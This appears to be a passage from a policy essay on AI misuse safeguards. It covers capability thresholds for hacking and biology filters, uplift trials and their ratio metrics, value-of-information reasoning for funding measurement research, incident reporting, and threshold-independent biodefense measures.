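A threshold gives a company a reason to build safeguards before it needs them. Anthropic published plans for its biological safeguards seven months before activating them. But it had no threshold for hacking, and it released its first broad hacking filter only two months after restricting Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a routing company said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because its safeguards interrupted them. By September Anthropic had cut false alarms from the hacking filter by 60%, partly by letting Fable 5.1 search for software flaws.

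The biology filter on Fable 5 was at least as blunt, even though biology had a threshold and Anthropic had worked on biological filters for more than a year, so a late start may not fully explain the bluntness. The earlier filters covered known weapons, but the new one had to cover advanced research, which suggests that a threshold prepares a company mainly for the danger it describes.

It is also hard to show that late preparation has caused much harm. Anthropic's threat report describes serious AI-assisted break-ins, but nobody knows how many an earlier threshold would have prevented. There is even less evidence on persuasion. If a model became dangerously persuasive, a developer without a threshold would have to decide what counts as dangerous and build the safeguards at the same time.

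### Comparable trials in every domain

Vaccaro and colleagues propose making uplift trials a standard part of safety testing. Each trial would compare the model alone, people with the model, and people with ordinary tools. The model-alone condition shows whether people contribute anything or merely copy the model's answers.

Uplift can be measured as performance with the model divided by performance without it. A ratio of 2 means the model doubles performance. Because the ratio has no units, researchers could compare results across laboratory work, hacking and persuasion.

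But equal ratios do not mean equal harm, since doubling the number of people who can make a virus is much worse than doubling the number who sign a petition. Ratios can mislead within a domain too. Righetti puts graduates' initial success rate between 0.1% and 4%. Adding 10 percentage points creates the same number of capable people at either end of that range, but it multiplies the success rate by 101 at the bottom and by 3.5 at the top. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest designing trials to detect, for example, a fivefold increase, and such a trial could miss the 3.5-fold increase.

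Because trials are slow, they would predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores and run another trial only when the prediction is worrying. These predictions would share the benchmarks' weaknesses, and they would be rough at first because there are so few large trials to learn from.

Safe substitute tasks are also hard to validate. Vaccaro and colleagues would accept a substitute if it predicted performance on similar tasks well enough, for instance by explaining more than a quarter of the variation. Researchers could check how well it predicts performance on other safe tasks, but not on a real attack.

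### Measuring what is most uncertain

Another remedy is to fund research where better information would most change decisions. In the allocation model, a developer that thinks H for biology is equally likely to be 100 or 1,000 can reduce expected harm to 121 units at best. Learning the true value before dividing its effort would lower that by 10%, to 109. If H for biology is 100, learning whether H for persuasion is 20 or 60 would reduce expected harm by only 3%.

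By this reasoning, funders should look at Righetti's three weakest inputs. Laboratory trials can improve the estimate of success, and intelligence agencies may have private data on motive. But the most uncertain quantities may also be the hardest to learn about, so a funder might spend a lot and find nothing. No study can reliably count the people who might someday want to start a pandemic, and research on which viruses would spread best could be dangerous to publish.

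### Learning from incidents

Reports of actual misuse avoid the problem of substitute tasks and can provide useful guidance that no benchmark could. For example, Anthropic concluded from its five biological cases that safeguards will need "account and institutional signals" to verify users, and enough retained data to identify misuse (quoted in Bettelheim and Owens, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, 2026).

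However, developers choose what to disclose. In *Anthropic report*, Gounder (2026) stresses that Anthropic acted voluntarily and that no legal guardrails protect against such use. Privacy also limits what developers can see. For example, Anthropic is introducing a system that keeps business customers' data on their own cloud infrastructure and, by default, leaves any human review to them. Developers of open models see even less. For rare catastrophes, incident data may arrive too late to help.

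### Safeguards that need no threshold

Some protections work regardless of how a model scores on tests. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes a RAND report with nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. These measures restrict access to dangerous information and materials, detect signs of misuse, and deter attackers, partly by preparing public health systems to respond well. They also offer some protection against people using open models, which no single company's filter can provide.

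Developers can also help defenders directly. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced a program that gives vetted developers and government partners advanced models for biological defense work. OpenAI can offer this help without first establishing how dangerous a model is.

Restricting biological data could slow medical research, so RAND's lead author, Steph Guerra, proposes tiered access that would still let legitimate scientists use the most sensitive datasets. Without a threshold, a company can also more easily delay a safeguard or abandon it when money is short. These measures would add to the concentration on biology. Project Glasswing is a close equivalent for hacking, but it is much less clear who the defenders would be for persuasion.
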